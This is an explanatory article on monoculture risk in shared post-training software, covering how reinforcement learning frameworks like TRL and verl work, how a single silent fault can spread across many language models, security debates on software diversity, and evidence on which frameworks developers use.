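# Monoculture risk in shared post-training software across AI developers

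## What post-training software does and how its faults can be shared

Monoculture risk in post-training software is the risk that one error in a widely used training program changes many language models at once. Competing organisations that keep their models and data separate often train those models with the same open-source code or copies of it. An error in that code can affect every model trained with it, and the developers may see no sign of trouble. Researchers seldom discuss the problem under this name, and most of the relevant information comes from records of particular bugs and research on how shared software fails in other fields.

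In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text well but is poor at answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may carry on with more questions about capitals, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Post-training then turns this raw model into something people can use. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists instruction following, reasoning and safety among the things post-training shapes. An error at this stage could therefore change how readily a model refuses dangerous requests or how often it gives confident answers without grounds, as well as lower its test scores.

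Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by computing a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce an error measure called the loss. A batch of examples is often too big for the memory of the processors (GPUs) that do this work, so the software splits it into micro-batches and sums their gradients before making one update, a technique called gradient accumulation.

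Few developers need to write this software themselves, because open-source frameworks (software libraries that run post-training) supply it. For example, the starter script in *GRPO Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's manual for the framework TRL, passes in only a model, a set of prompts and a function that scores responses. TRL provides the rest.

### One step of reinforcement learning

"Everything else" is a lot of code, as a single training step shows. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning libraries, divides this step in TRL into seven phases, from drawing prompts to passing on the new weights. A run repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

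The software first draws a batch of prompts. The model being trained, called the policy, then generates several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. A scoring function gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences or a check against a known answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the maximum dose of a drug, and the developer awards 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Of four rollouts, one gives the right figure, one says "I don't know" and two give wrong figures.

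A raw reward is of little use until there is something to compare it with. The software therefore converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout did than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on which much early work with chat models relied, trains an additional model to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the additional model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

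advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.96. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.31, each wrong answer gets −0.78, and "I don't know" gets +0.26 because its reward was above the group's average. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to learning.

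The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model usually taken just before reinforcement learning begins. The software runs the reference policy over the same rollouts and compares its token probabilities with those of the policy. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, whereas Shao and colleagues add it directly to the loss.

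To compute the loss, the software takes each token of each rollout and divides the probability that the policy gives it now by the probability it had when the rollout was generated. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and limits the range over which the ratio counts, typically to within 20 per cent of 1, so that no single update moves the model too far. It must leave prompt tokens and padding, the filler that makes sequences equally long, out of the sum. *Overview of RL for LLMs*, a technical blog post that walks through simplified TRL code, shows how much of the work is simple bookkeeping that has to be right, such as padding prompts on the left and responses on the right, then masking whatever follows the end of a response.

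Lowering the loss makes the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. An optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights, and the software copies the new weights to the generating engine for the next batch of prompts.

That engine is often a separate program from the one that does the training, because generation is the slow part. Hugging Face estimates that one batch of very long rollouts from a model with 32 billion parameters can take hours to generate. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they use different numerical precision and different low-level routines. This is called the training-inference mismatch, and frameworks contain additional code to correct for it.

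### The objective behind the step

All these phases serve one aim, which Lambert and most of the field write in roughly this form:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response the policy generates to it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. E is the expected value, or average, over prompts and responses. π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. It equals the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. It is especially large when the policy favours text that the reference policy would almost never produce. Calculating it exactly would require covering every possible response, so frameworks use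 one of several formulas to estimate it from the sampled tokens.

The larger the coefficient β, the more strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point to increase its reward. The penalty exists because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms of optimising the reward too hard.

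Each symbol in the objective corresponds to a piece of code. If the code for r or the KL term is wrong, the optimiser maximises a different objective just as efficiently.

### Four ways a fault becomes common

A software monoculture is wide reliance on the same code, so that one fault affects many users. It shows up statistically as correlated failure, meaning that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose three developers each write their own training code, and each has a one-in-ten chance of making a certain mistake. If the mistakes are independent, all three make it one time in a thousand. If they instead share one framework that has the same one-in-ten chance of containing the mistake, all three have the fault one time in ten. The expected number of faulty models is 0.3 in both cases, but with the shared framework the fault affects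 either all three models or none.

Post-training frameworks can share a fault through a common dependency, since even two that look like rivals may be built on the same package. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSpeed, a library for spreading training over many GPUs, as a shared dependency for users of TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. An error in DeepSpeed can reach users of all three. Running the same task on two of these frameworks would not necessarily expose the error, because both could return the same wrong result. Such errors are comparatively easy to repair, though, because a single correction to the shared package fixes the problem for every project and user that installs the new version.

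A fork is a copy of a project's code that its new owners develop separately. On a smaller scale, programmers paste single files into their own projects. Either kind of copy includes every fault the original had when it was copied. Later corrections to the original reach the copy only if someone notices them and carries them over, and by then the two versions may have diverged so far that the corrections no longer fit. Copies are also hard to count, because a project's list of installed packages may not show where a pasted file came from.

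Code that is correct in one setting can also be wrong when reused in another. Limozin and colleagues trace one way of averaging the loss back to pretraining software, which packs text so that every portion holds the same number of tokens. The method is correct there, but it gives the wrong weights in supervised fine-tuning, where responses vary in length.

A shared default, the setting a framework uses when the user chooses none, can spread a problem even when no line of code is wrong. TRL sets β to 0.0, so GRPO in TRL runs without a KL penalty unless the user asks for one, even though the formula in *DeepSeekMath* includes it. Hugging Face documents this choice and cites recent studies in which the penalty proved inessential. The decision is defensible, but a developer who had read only the original paper would assume that a penalty was in force. TRL also logs the KL divergence only when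 β is nonzero, so the developer would not see the figure that shows the model's drift. A user who wants to follow a particular published recipe has to set β by hand. For example, a sample configuration for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 0.001.

Teams that share no code at all can still share a mistake if they work from the same published formula. The original GRPO loss divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. A token in a response of four tokens then counts for a quarter, and a token in a response of seven tokens for a seventh, so a long wrong answer gets a milder correction per token than a short one. Any team that implemented the formula faithfully took on this bias, and checking the code against the paper would have found nothing amiss. (TRL's default loss now leaves out the division, for this reason.)

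Separate implementation offers some protection even here, because formulas leave some details unspecified. A standard deviation, for instance, can be calculated by dividing by the number of rollouts or by one fewer, as in the dose example above. With four rollouts, that choice alone changes every advantage by about 15 per cent. Two teams that choose differently will get different numbers and so have a reason to investigate, which they would not have if they ran the same file.

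### Why silence matters

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, 2025) classifies bugs by symptom and lists crashes and failed builds separately from "incorrect functionality". Silent faults are the most troublesome kind of incorrect functionality because training finishes normally but produces a different result than correct code would have.

A crash mostly wastes time. The run stops, an error message usually gives some idea of where it failed, and the user has good reason to report the problem. Wide sharing of the software helps here, since the first user to report a crash may spare all the others. A silent fault gives users no reason to report anything, because training appears to have worked. The training loss falls, the software saves a finished model, and the model's test scores look plausible because nobody knows what they would have been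 without the fault.

In a hypothetical case, one developer is building a medical assistant, another a legal search tool and a third a coding helper. All three use the same framework, which by default raises negative rewards to zero. This setting is left over from mathematics training, where scores ranged only from 0 to 1. All three developers have written the same sensible scoring rule as in the dose example, with −1 for a wrong answer, and none has changed the default.

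The rewards 1, 0, −1 and −1 now enter the calculation as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer's advantage becomes +1.5, and the other three rollouts get −0.5 each, so "I don't know" drops from +0.26 to the same level as the wrong answers. Training now makes admissions of ignorance less likely, while a guess is still rewarded when it happens to be right. The logged average reward for this prompt is also too high, at 0.25 instead of the −0.25 that the developer's own rule would have given.

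All three models end up more likely to guess. If the developers compared their models, each would find the same tendency in the other two and might well conclude that this is just how language models behave.

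## Three views of the risk

The three developers in that example could each draw a different lesson from it. One might wish they had used separate frameworks, so that the fault would have reached only one of them. Another might say that their framework needed more testers rather than more competing frameworks. The third might point out that the largest AI companies probably train on their own software, so the fault would never have affected the models most people use. Most of the published argument about separate and shared code comes from computer security, where specialists have debated the question since the early 2000s.

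### Diversity as a safeguard

In September 2003, seven security specialists warned about software monoculture in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), arguing that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a danger. Geer, the lead author, explained why in a magazine debate soon afterwards, *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He argued that the owners of a unique system, such as the GPS satellites, can protect it by paying for duplicates and layers of defence. A cascade, in which each computer that falls to an attack goes on to attack others, is harder to stop. It spreads most easily when all the computers are alike, because whatever worked on one will work on the next. Geer concluded that "the only answer is platform diversity."

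The arithmetic is simple. If an organisation ran operating systems from ten vendors who did not share code, Bradner (2004) calculated, a flaw in one of them would put only about a tenth of its machines at risk. (Bradner thought this irrelevant in practice, since it would be hard to find more than three suitable vendors.)

A training fault spreads when a team installs a package or copies a file. Unlike a worm, it does not move between companies' computers on its own, and nobody directs it at a target. The security argument still applies to exposure, since everyone who runs the same code has the same flaw. Bradner's condition also applies, and frameworks that share DeepSpeed do not meet it.

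Limozin and colleagues argue directly for diversity in post-training software. After tracing weak results in several papers to faults in shared software, they conclude that "framework-level diversity is essential for robustness" and urge researchers to check results on independently written frameworks. They value diversity largely because it helps detect faults, whereas Geer wanted it to contain damage. In their work, verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, gave better results on the same task, which helped confirm the faults.

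The difference affects how valuable diversity is. In the earlier calculation, sharing a framework left the expected number of faulty models unchanged, so containment is worthwhile only if three faulty models at once do more harm than three at different times. This is plausible. For example, a doctor who doubts one assistant's answer about a dose can ask a second assistant, but this helps little if both have the same fault. Detection is valuable even if simultaneous faults do no extra harm, because finding a fault early reduces the total number of models it affects.

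### Sharing as a safeguard

By 2010 Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 warning with six others, had come to doubt parts of it. In *Software Monoculture*, he named three flaws in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which is why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires more expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is far safer than two run by less expert staff. Third, two systems are little better than one, whereas the South American potato crops cited as a model of diversity have hundreds of varieties. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to protect the systems already in use.

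All three points apply to post-training to some degree. Users of one framework train different models on different data with different settings, and a fault may take effect only under some of these conditions. The DeepSpeed fault, for example, occurred only with a particular memory-saving option. The number of users a framework has is therefore an upper limit on the number of models a fault has changed. Expertise is also scarce, because these programs require people who understand both reinforcement learning and distributed computing. Spreading them over ten projects would leave fewer on each.

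Sharing also lets users help one another. In *Homogeneity as an Advantage*, Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues (2010) proposed VERNIER, a system in which people running the same application pool what they know to diagnose and respond to attacks. A thousand users of one program will probably meet a rare failure sooner than ten users of each of a hundred programs. This advantage largely disappears when faults are silent, because users have nothing to report.

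Aucsmith, who answered Geer in the magazine debate, compared computers to aircraft. An airline standardises its fleet, even though a design defect could ground all of it, because a mixed fleet costs more to buy, run and maintain. The comparison is fair about cost but less reassuring about silent faults, since an airline grounds its fleet only after someone has found the defect.

The US Air Force faced the choice in earnest in 2007, when it planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Eighteen speakers from industry and universities discussed the plan at a workshop that October. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the findings together with Ken Birman. They distinguish three kinds of attack:

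- Configuration attacks exploit a poor set-up by an administrator or user. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one careful set-up for everyone. In a highly diverse network, some machine will almost certainly have a bad one.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the program itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- Trust attacks exploit the trust that machines on the same network place in each other. Diversity makes these easier, since an attacker can break into whichever machine is weakest and reach the others from there.

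Schneider and Birman advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed configuration attacks were the most common, though the workshop had no data to confirm this.

Configuration and technology attacks have close counterparts in post-training, even without an attacker. Picking a bad value for β is a configuration error, which a well-chosen default prevents for thousands of users. A mistake in the framework's loss calculation is a technology fault, and sharing the framework spreads it to more users. Sharing helps on balance if the configuration errors it prevents would have done more damage than the technology faults it spreads.

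The workshop's remedy for technology attacks was to keep the monoculture and vary it automatically. Windows Vista already placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory, so an attack relying on a fixed position would probably crash the program instead of taking it over. This remedy does not work for training faults because randomising a program's layout leaves its calculations unchanged, so every randomised copy of a wrong formula would return the same wrong number.

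Separate code can also create errors. The engine that generates rollouts and the engine that trains on them usually have their own copies of the code for the same model. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the teams behind vLLM (a generating engine) and TorchTitan (a training engine) made the two agree exactly. The teams call this fragile because any slight change to either copy would break the match, and they want one shared copy to rule out "accidental human errors".

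This is a good reason to share code within one training run, where the two engines have to agree, but a weaker reason for two companies to share code, since nobody needs their models to match. With one copy, a mistake would also affect both generation and training, so the mismatch that might have exposed it would disappear. The teams do not discuss this drawback.

A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, uses the example of two pumps to explain when diversity can be expected to help. Each pump must be enough by itself. The failure of one must not make failure of the other more likely, and they must not depend on a shared resource. Their designs must differ deeply enough that they are unlikely to have the same faults, and they must work well together. Diversity without these conditions can do harm, as it would if 30 per cent of drivers were told to switch to the other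 side of the road.

Post-training frameworks meet the conditions unevenly. There is some redundancy, because users can often switch to another company's model. But frameworks that depend on DeepSpeed share a resource, and frameworks based on the same published formula may differ only superficially.

### The view that the risk is limited

One can also infer a more relaxed view from the evidence, without attributing it to any particular author. Its premises are that the largest developers run their own training software and that many faults come from published formulas rather than any one framework.

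If the first premise is true, a fault in TRL may change many academic models and the products of smaller companies, but not the assistants with the most users. The premise is hard to check because outsiders seldom see a large company's training code. Even if it is true, large developers are not completely protected, since a program written in-house can still contain copied files or call a public package. They also read research papers, and Limozin and colleagues warn that the faults they found could invalidate findings in other areas that rely on the same frameworks. A company that has never run the faulty code can still suffer from it by adopting a training method that a faulty comparison favoured.

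The second premise has firmer support. The length bias in GRPO came from the published formula, and the averaging error inherited from pretraining software turned up in OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. Having many frameworks offers little protection if their developers all copy the same equation. Schneider and Birman made the equivalent point about the web when they wrote that "standards are a form of monoculture", since different programs that implement a flawed standard share its flaw.

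On this view, openness matters more than the number of frameworks. If developers publish their code, settings and known errors, others can check the formula itself. But openness has limits. Public descriptions of the averaging error date from October 2024, yet Limozin and colleagues still found it in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory in 2026.

### What research on algorithmic monoculture adds

Since 2021, a separate line of research has examined "algorithmic monoculture", mostly in decisions such as hiring and lending. This work covers shared decision rules, data and models. It does not test shared training code, so it offers mechanisms and measurement methods but no direct evidence about frameworks.

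In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

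Suppose, for example, that three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking 60 per cent. (Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the expected worth of the person a firm hires.

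| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and end up with 1.236 when they could have had 1.241. This happens because the firm that chooses second, if it shares the algorithm, must take the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. If it used its own ranking, it would assess the remaining applicants afresh.

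Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, such a case exists however accurate the firms' own rankings are. First, when two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on that list. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm before it ranked less accurately.

Developers choosing a framework have a similar incentive. Each one benefits from the better framework and has little reason to weigh the harm of making its failures coincide with everyone else's. The theorem itself does not apply here, because the loss it describes arises from two firms being unable to hire the same person, whereas two developers can run the same training code.

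In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same components will more often fail the same people. To test it, they divided the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10 per cent of people independently, all three will fail the same person in one case in a thousand. If the observed rate is one in a hundred, the ratio is 10.

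They first tested shared data, using records that included German credit contracts and answers to a US census survey. They compared models for different tasks trained on exactly the same people's records with models that were each trained on their own sample from the same source. Sharing records led to more joint failures, with some exceptions. The models' error rates were almost identical in both arrangements, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

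Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on the pretrained model CLIP failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch, contrary to the prediction. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch had all learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training guarded against this. On text, a method that left 99.92 per cent of the pretrained parameters unchanged produced about as much joint failure as one that adjusted them all.

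Bommasani and colleagues mention software libraries such as PyTorch among the things that machine-learning researchers share, but their experiments cover only data and models. At most, their findings are a reason not to judge the risk from shared frameworks by the amount of code in common, since one shared line can matter more than thousands of others.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. Some errors come from random choices made in training, and rerunning the program with new random numbers may produce a model that gets the case right. Errors can also come from the data. Suppose 1 per cent of good applicants belong to an unusual group. A shared sample of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them, and every model trained on such a sample may reject the whole group,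 however often the developers rerun the program. A wrong line of code resembles an error from the data, because rerunning the program with new random numbers will not remove it.

### Doubts about the monoculture argument

Manish Raghavan, co-author of the 2021 theorem, has since co-written two papers that question how far the worry is justified. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. With three applicants and two jobs, one person misses out whether or not the firms use the same ranking. They also doubt that separate algorithms make independent errors, since the algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

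Hedden and Raghavan concede that several independent algorithms together can hold more information than one of similar quality. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms with one shared estimate. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, though they accept that building one may be impractical.

The reply about jobs does not apply to training faults, because it depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and nothing fixes the number of faulty models. The averaging result is more useful. It suggests that checking a shared framework's results against independent implementations could provide some of the benefits of diversity. Those implementations would have to be truly independent, and someone would still have to write and maintain them.

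Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models seem to agree too much depends on the baseline researchers choose for comparison. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting each remaining question right, they will agree 76 per cent of the time without influencing each other or sharing anything.

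Jo and colleagues corrected for question difficulty when comparing 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues could not tell whether that result meant that the 72 models were close to independent or that they were too similar for the method to reveal what they shared. The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the comparison gets a question wrong, it treats the question as hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared as they added models from other companies.

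Anyone who looks for a training fault by comparing finished models can make the same mistake. If every model was trained with the same faulty code, their shared error would look like evidence that the task is difficult. To avoid this, the medical, legal and coding developers in the earlier example would need at least one model trained with different code, or a way to test the training software directly.

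### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement is over three factual questions. The first is how much post-training code developers share, counting copied files and common packages as well as frameworks. If the largest companies share very little, the case that the risk is limited becomes much stronger. The second is whether faults spread between projects or mostly stay where they began. The third is whether the faults that spread change how models behave, since they may only lower a few test scores.

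The case for sharing depends heavily on how quickly fixes spread, particularly to forks. If programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes, more frameworks would add a good deal of work and little protection, so the case for diversity depends on whether separate implementations fail independently.

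## How much post-training software developers share

Nobody can currently compile a full list of post-trained models and the code behind them, because most training happens in private. The public evidence on how much developers share consists of popularity counts, download figures, projects' accounts of their own origins and a few technical reports. It suggests that smaller teams cluster on a few frameworks, especially TRL and verl, while the largest developers mostly use their own. Both groups rely on many of the same underlying packages.

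### Counting stars and downloads

Hugging Face's March 2026 survey covers 16 open-source libraries designed from the start for asynchronous training, in which generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs. It leaves out TRL, which did not qualify, and OpenRLHF, so it covers only part of the field. Large companies maintain many of the 16, including Alibaba's ROLL, Ant Group's AReaL, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, Google's Tunix, Meta's TorchForge and verl, which ByteDance started. Startups, universities and research institutes maintain most of the others.

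Their popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub was very uneven. verl had 19,673 stars, about a third of the total for all 16. ART, a library for training agents, had 8,952, and the other 14 had fewer than 5,000 each.

A star is only a bookmark. It costs one click, and people who star a project may never run it. Downloads are closer to use, and the two measures disagree badly in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which includes a comparison of popular post-training tools. These are the seven with download figures from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages:

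| Tool | GitHub stars | PyPI downloads per month |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Factory | 69,000 | 25,600 |
| verl | 20,200 | 101,600 |
| TRL | 17,800 | 3,000,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 9,200 | 3,600 |
| torchtune | 5,700 | 370,900 |
| Tinker | 3,000 | 363,300 |
| OAT | 600 | 218 |

Llama-Factory has almost four times as many stars as TRL but less than 1 per cent of its downloads. Downloads are also more concentrated than stars. Two downloads picked at random from this table belong to the same project 62 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of TRL, compared with 36 per cent for two stars.

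Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. According to PyPI Stats, which tracks them, they may include automated builds and mirrors (servers that copy the whole index). One company whose test system reinstalls TRL after every code change could add hundreds of downloads a day. Copying the code straight from GitHub, as verl's maintainers recommend for some of their example recipes, isn't counted as a download. TRL's roughly 30-to-1 download lead over verl therefore probably overstates its lead in use.

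Counts of dependent projects can help show who builds on a package, but they miss private code. The *trl* entry in the package index ecosyste.ms lists 47 packages and 52 repositories that depend on TRL. At least some of the entry's data is old, since it shows fewer than half the stars TRL had in March 2026. Hugging Face itself calls the projects that depend on TRL "largely invisible".

Fork counts are no better a measure, because GitHub counts a fork whenever someone makes a personal copy, often just to propose a small change. ecosyste.ms recorded 2,163 forks of TRL in about August 2025, and Snyk's *verl* lists about 2,960 for verl in January 2026. Presumably, people go on to develop far fewer of these copies separately, and those are the ones that can miss a correction.

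### Lines of descent

Tracing which projects contain which others is more informative. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examined the code history of seven frameworks and noted where other popular projects get their training code. Unsloth, a fine-tuning tool with 78,250 stars in October 2026, builds its reinforcement learning trainers on TRL. ms-swift does the same, and ART trains through both Unsloth and TRL. The second most popular library in Hugging Face's survey therefore uses TRL, which the survey left out.

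Llama-Factory also relies on TRL for PPO and for several methods that learn from human preferences. Hugging Face acknowledges that if TRL's developers rename an argument or change a default, the change quickly reaches projects such as Unsloth and Axolotl. People can therefore train with TRL's settings without knowing they have installed it.

verl has descendants of its own. Griggs and Moritz (2025), in *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs*, compared ten libraries and found that RAGEN, a library for training agents over several turns of interaction, uses verl to do the training. RAGEN adds its own handling of environments, the simulated settings in which an agent acts. A fault in verl's loss calculation could therefore reach RAGEN's users, whereas a fault in RAGEN's environments would not reach verl's. verl's maintainers list more than 70 projects built with their framework, including RAGEN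 and rLLM.

Miles, another of the 16 libraries, descends from slime, a framework from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and its developers call it a fork. LMSYS's launch announcement, *Introducing Miles* (2025), says the team had sent most of its recent additions back to slime. New code, including any new mistakes, can therefore pass between the two libraries in both directions. They are not fully independent implementations, although Hugging Face lists them as two of its 16.

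Acknowledgements can also make projects look more closely related than they are. verl's maintainers say that NeMo-Aligner, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF inspired its design. Borrowing a design may spread a mistaken idea, but it does not copy bugs from the original code.

### The layers underneath

At a lower level, a framework is roughly a choice of three components, as the engineering survey *RL Infrastructure for the Mathematically Inclined* describes it:

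- a training engine, usually DeepSpeed, FSDP or Megatron.
- a generating engine, usually vLLM or SGLang.
- an orchestrator, which starts the programs and moves data between them, often Ray.

The framework adds the code for rewards, advantages and the loss. Almost everything is built on PyTorch, the library that performs the basic arithmetic on the GPU and includes FSDP. Miles is a typical framework, and combines Megatron, SGLang and Ray, according to PyTorch's *Miles* (2026).

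Hugging Face's comparison shows how few choices there are at each layer. All 16 libraries can generate with vLLM or SGLang, with 14 supporting vLLM and nine supporting SGLang. For training, eight offer Megatron, eight offer FSDP and five offer DeepSpeed, and some offer more than one. Eight of the 16 libraries use Ray. Google's Tunix differs most from the others because it trains with Google's JAX instead of PyTorch, but it too can generate with vLLM.

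Suppose a team gets a strange result in slime, which trains with Megatron and generates with SGLang, and reruns the task in verl as a check. verl can use the same two engines. If it does, the rerun tests slime's reward and loss code but would probably reproduce any fault in Megatron or SGLang. Running verl with FSDP and vLLM instead would test the engines as well. The DeepSpeed fault that Limozin and colleagues found was in this kind of shared engine.

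More frameworks use Ray than any other orchestrator, but Ray does not compute the loss, so a fault in it seems more likely to stop or slow a run than to change a model without anyone noticing. A wrong gradient in a training engine is more dangerous, even if fewer frameworks use that engine.

Frameworks also take methods from the same papers. One such method is GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token. Pan found that TRL included it three days after its developers published it, and that four other frameworks followed within a week. All seven frameworks in the study now offer both GSPO and "clip-higher", which raises the upper limit on the probability ratio. The clip-higher setting is called `epsilon_high` in TRL and `clip_ratio_high` in verl. A search for copied code could miss shared methods like these.

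But such popular methods are rare. Of 1,598 papers proposing a general reinforcement learning method, only 37 had their method included in any of the seven frameworks. Pan also cautions that "inclusion is not use", since few people may use a method that a framework offers.

### Which models were trained with what

Model developers sometimes name the framework they used to post-train a particular model in its technical report, which is better evidence than any popularity count. Pan read the reports of 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. The table combines the frameworks named in those reports with statements from framework developers and Hugging Face.

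| Model | Year | Developer | Framework | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro (reinforcement learning preview) | 2025 | ByteDance | verl | verl |
| Seed-Thinking-v1.5 | 2025 | ByteDance | verl | verl |
| Llama-Nemotron | 2025 | NVIDIA | NeMo-Aligner | Pan |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | Z.ai | slime | Pan |
| GLM-4.6 | 2025 | Z.ai | slime | LMSYS |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 2025 | Meituan | DORA | Pan |
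| Ring-1T | 2025 | Ant Group | AReaL | Pan |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 2026 | Meituan | DORA | Pan |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2026 | MiniMax | Forge | Hugging Face |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | NVIDIA | NeMo-RL | Pan |
| Ling and Ring 2.6 | 2026 | Ant Group | AReaL | Pan |

In every row, the developer used a framework that it had built or helped to build. Models from the same company often share a framework, but no two companies in the table do. This supports the view that a fault in one framework would not affect most leading models at once. However, the table is small and leaves out companies that do not name their software. Pan's sample also misses some large models, such as Qwen3, because it includes only reports that mention reinforcement learning in the title or abstract.

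Most of these frameworks are also public, so a framework can be both in-house and shared. A fault in slime could affect Z.ai's GLM models, the Miles framework and any outside team that uses slime or Miles. Z.ai's own experts may also be the first to notice the fault, which would help the other teams.

Smaller developers more often use someone else's framework. The projects on verl's list include Skywork's OR1 reasoning models and a 32-billion-parameter coding model from All Hands AI. Cross-company use also extends to large models. verl's maintainers report that a group called Mind Lab used it with a trillion-parameter model, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

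verl's maintainers also name 32 organisations that have adopted the framework or contributed to it, among them Microsoft Research, Amazon and Alibaba's Qwen team. It would be a mistake to read this as a list of companies whose main models depend on verl. Moonshot AI and Meituan are both on it, yet Pan records in-house systems for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Meituan's LongCat models. A company can use verl for research and something else for its main product.

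### What the largest developers disclose

Pan also classifies the training systems behind OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 as in-house. The gpt-oss report gives no detail about which of the widely shared methods OpenAI used. It covers an open-weight model, so it also doesn't establish what OpenAI uses for its closed models.

Google and Meta have published training software, including Google's Tunix and Meta's TorchForge. Meta also has LlamaRL, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a PyTorch-based framework for models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. A company may not train its main models with the library it publishes, so Tunix is weak evidence about which software Google uses to train Gemini.

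Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI maintains any of the frameworks in Hugging Face's survey or Pan's list. Each company may use training software it built privately or a heavily modified private copy of a public framework, but outsiders cannot tell which from these sources.

The label "in-house" also describes only the top layer of the software, since a company's own reward and loss code may still run on PyTorch, Megatron or vLLM. How much the developers of the largest closed models share these lower layers is unknown.

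### Hosted training

Some developers now rent training as a service. Customers of Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, write the outer training loop on their own computers and send the heavy computation to the company's GPUs. Hugging Face describes the service as offering only low-level operations, so customers still write part of the method. The software that connects to Tinker has 363,300 monthly downloads, but this figure doesn't measure how many customers train models with the service.

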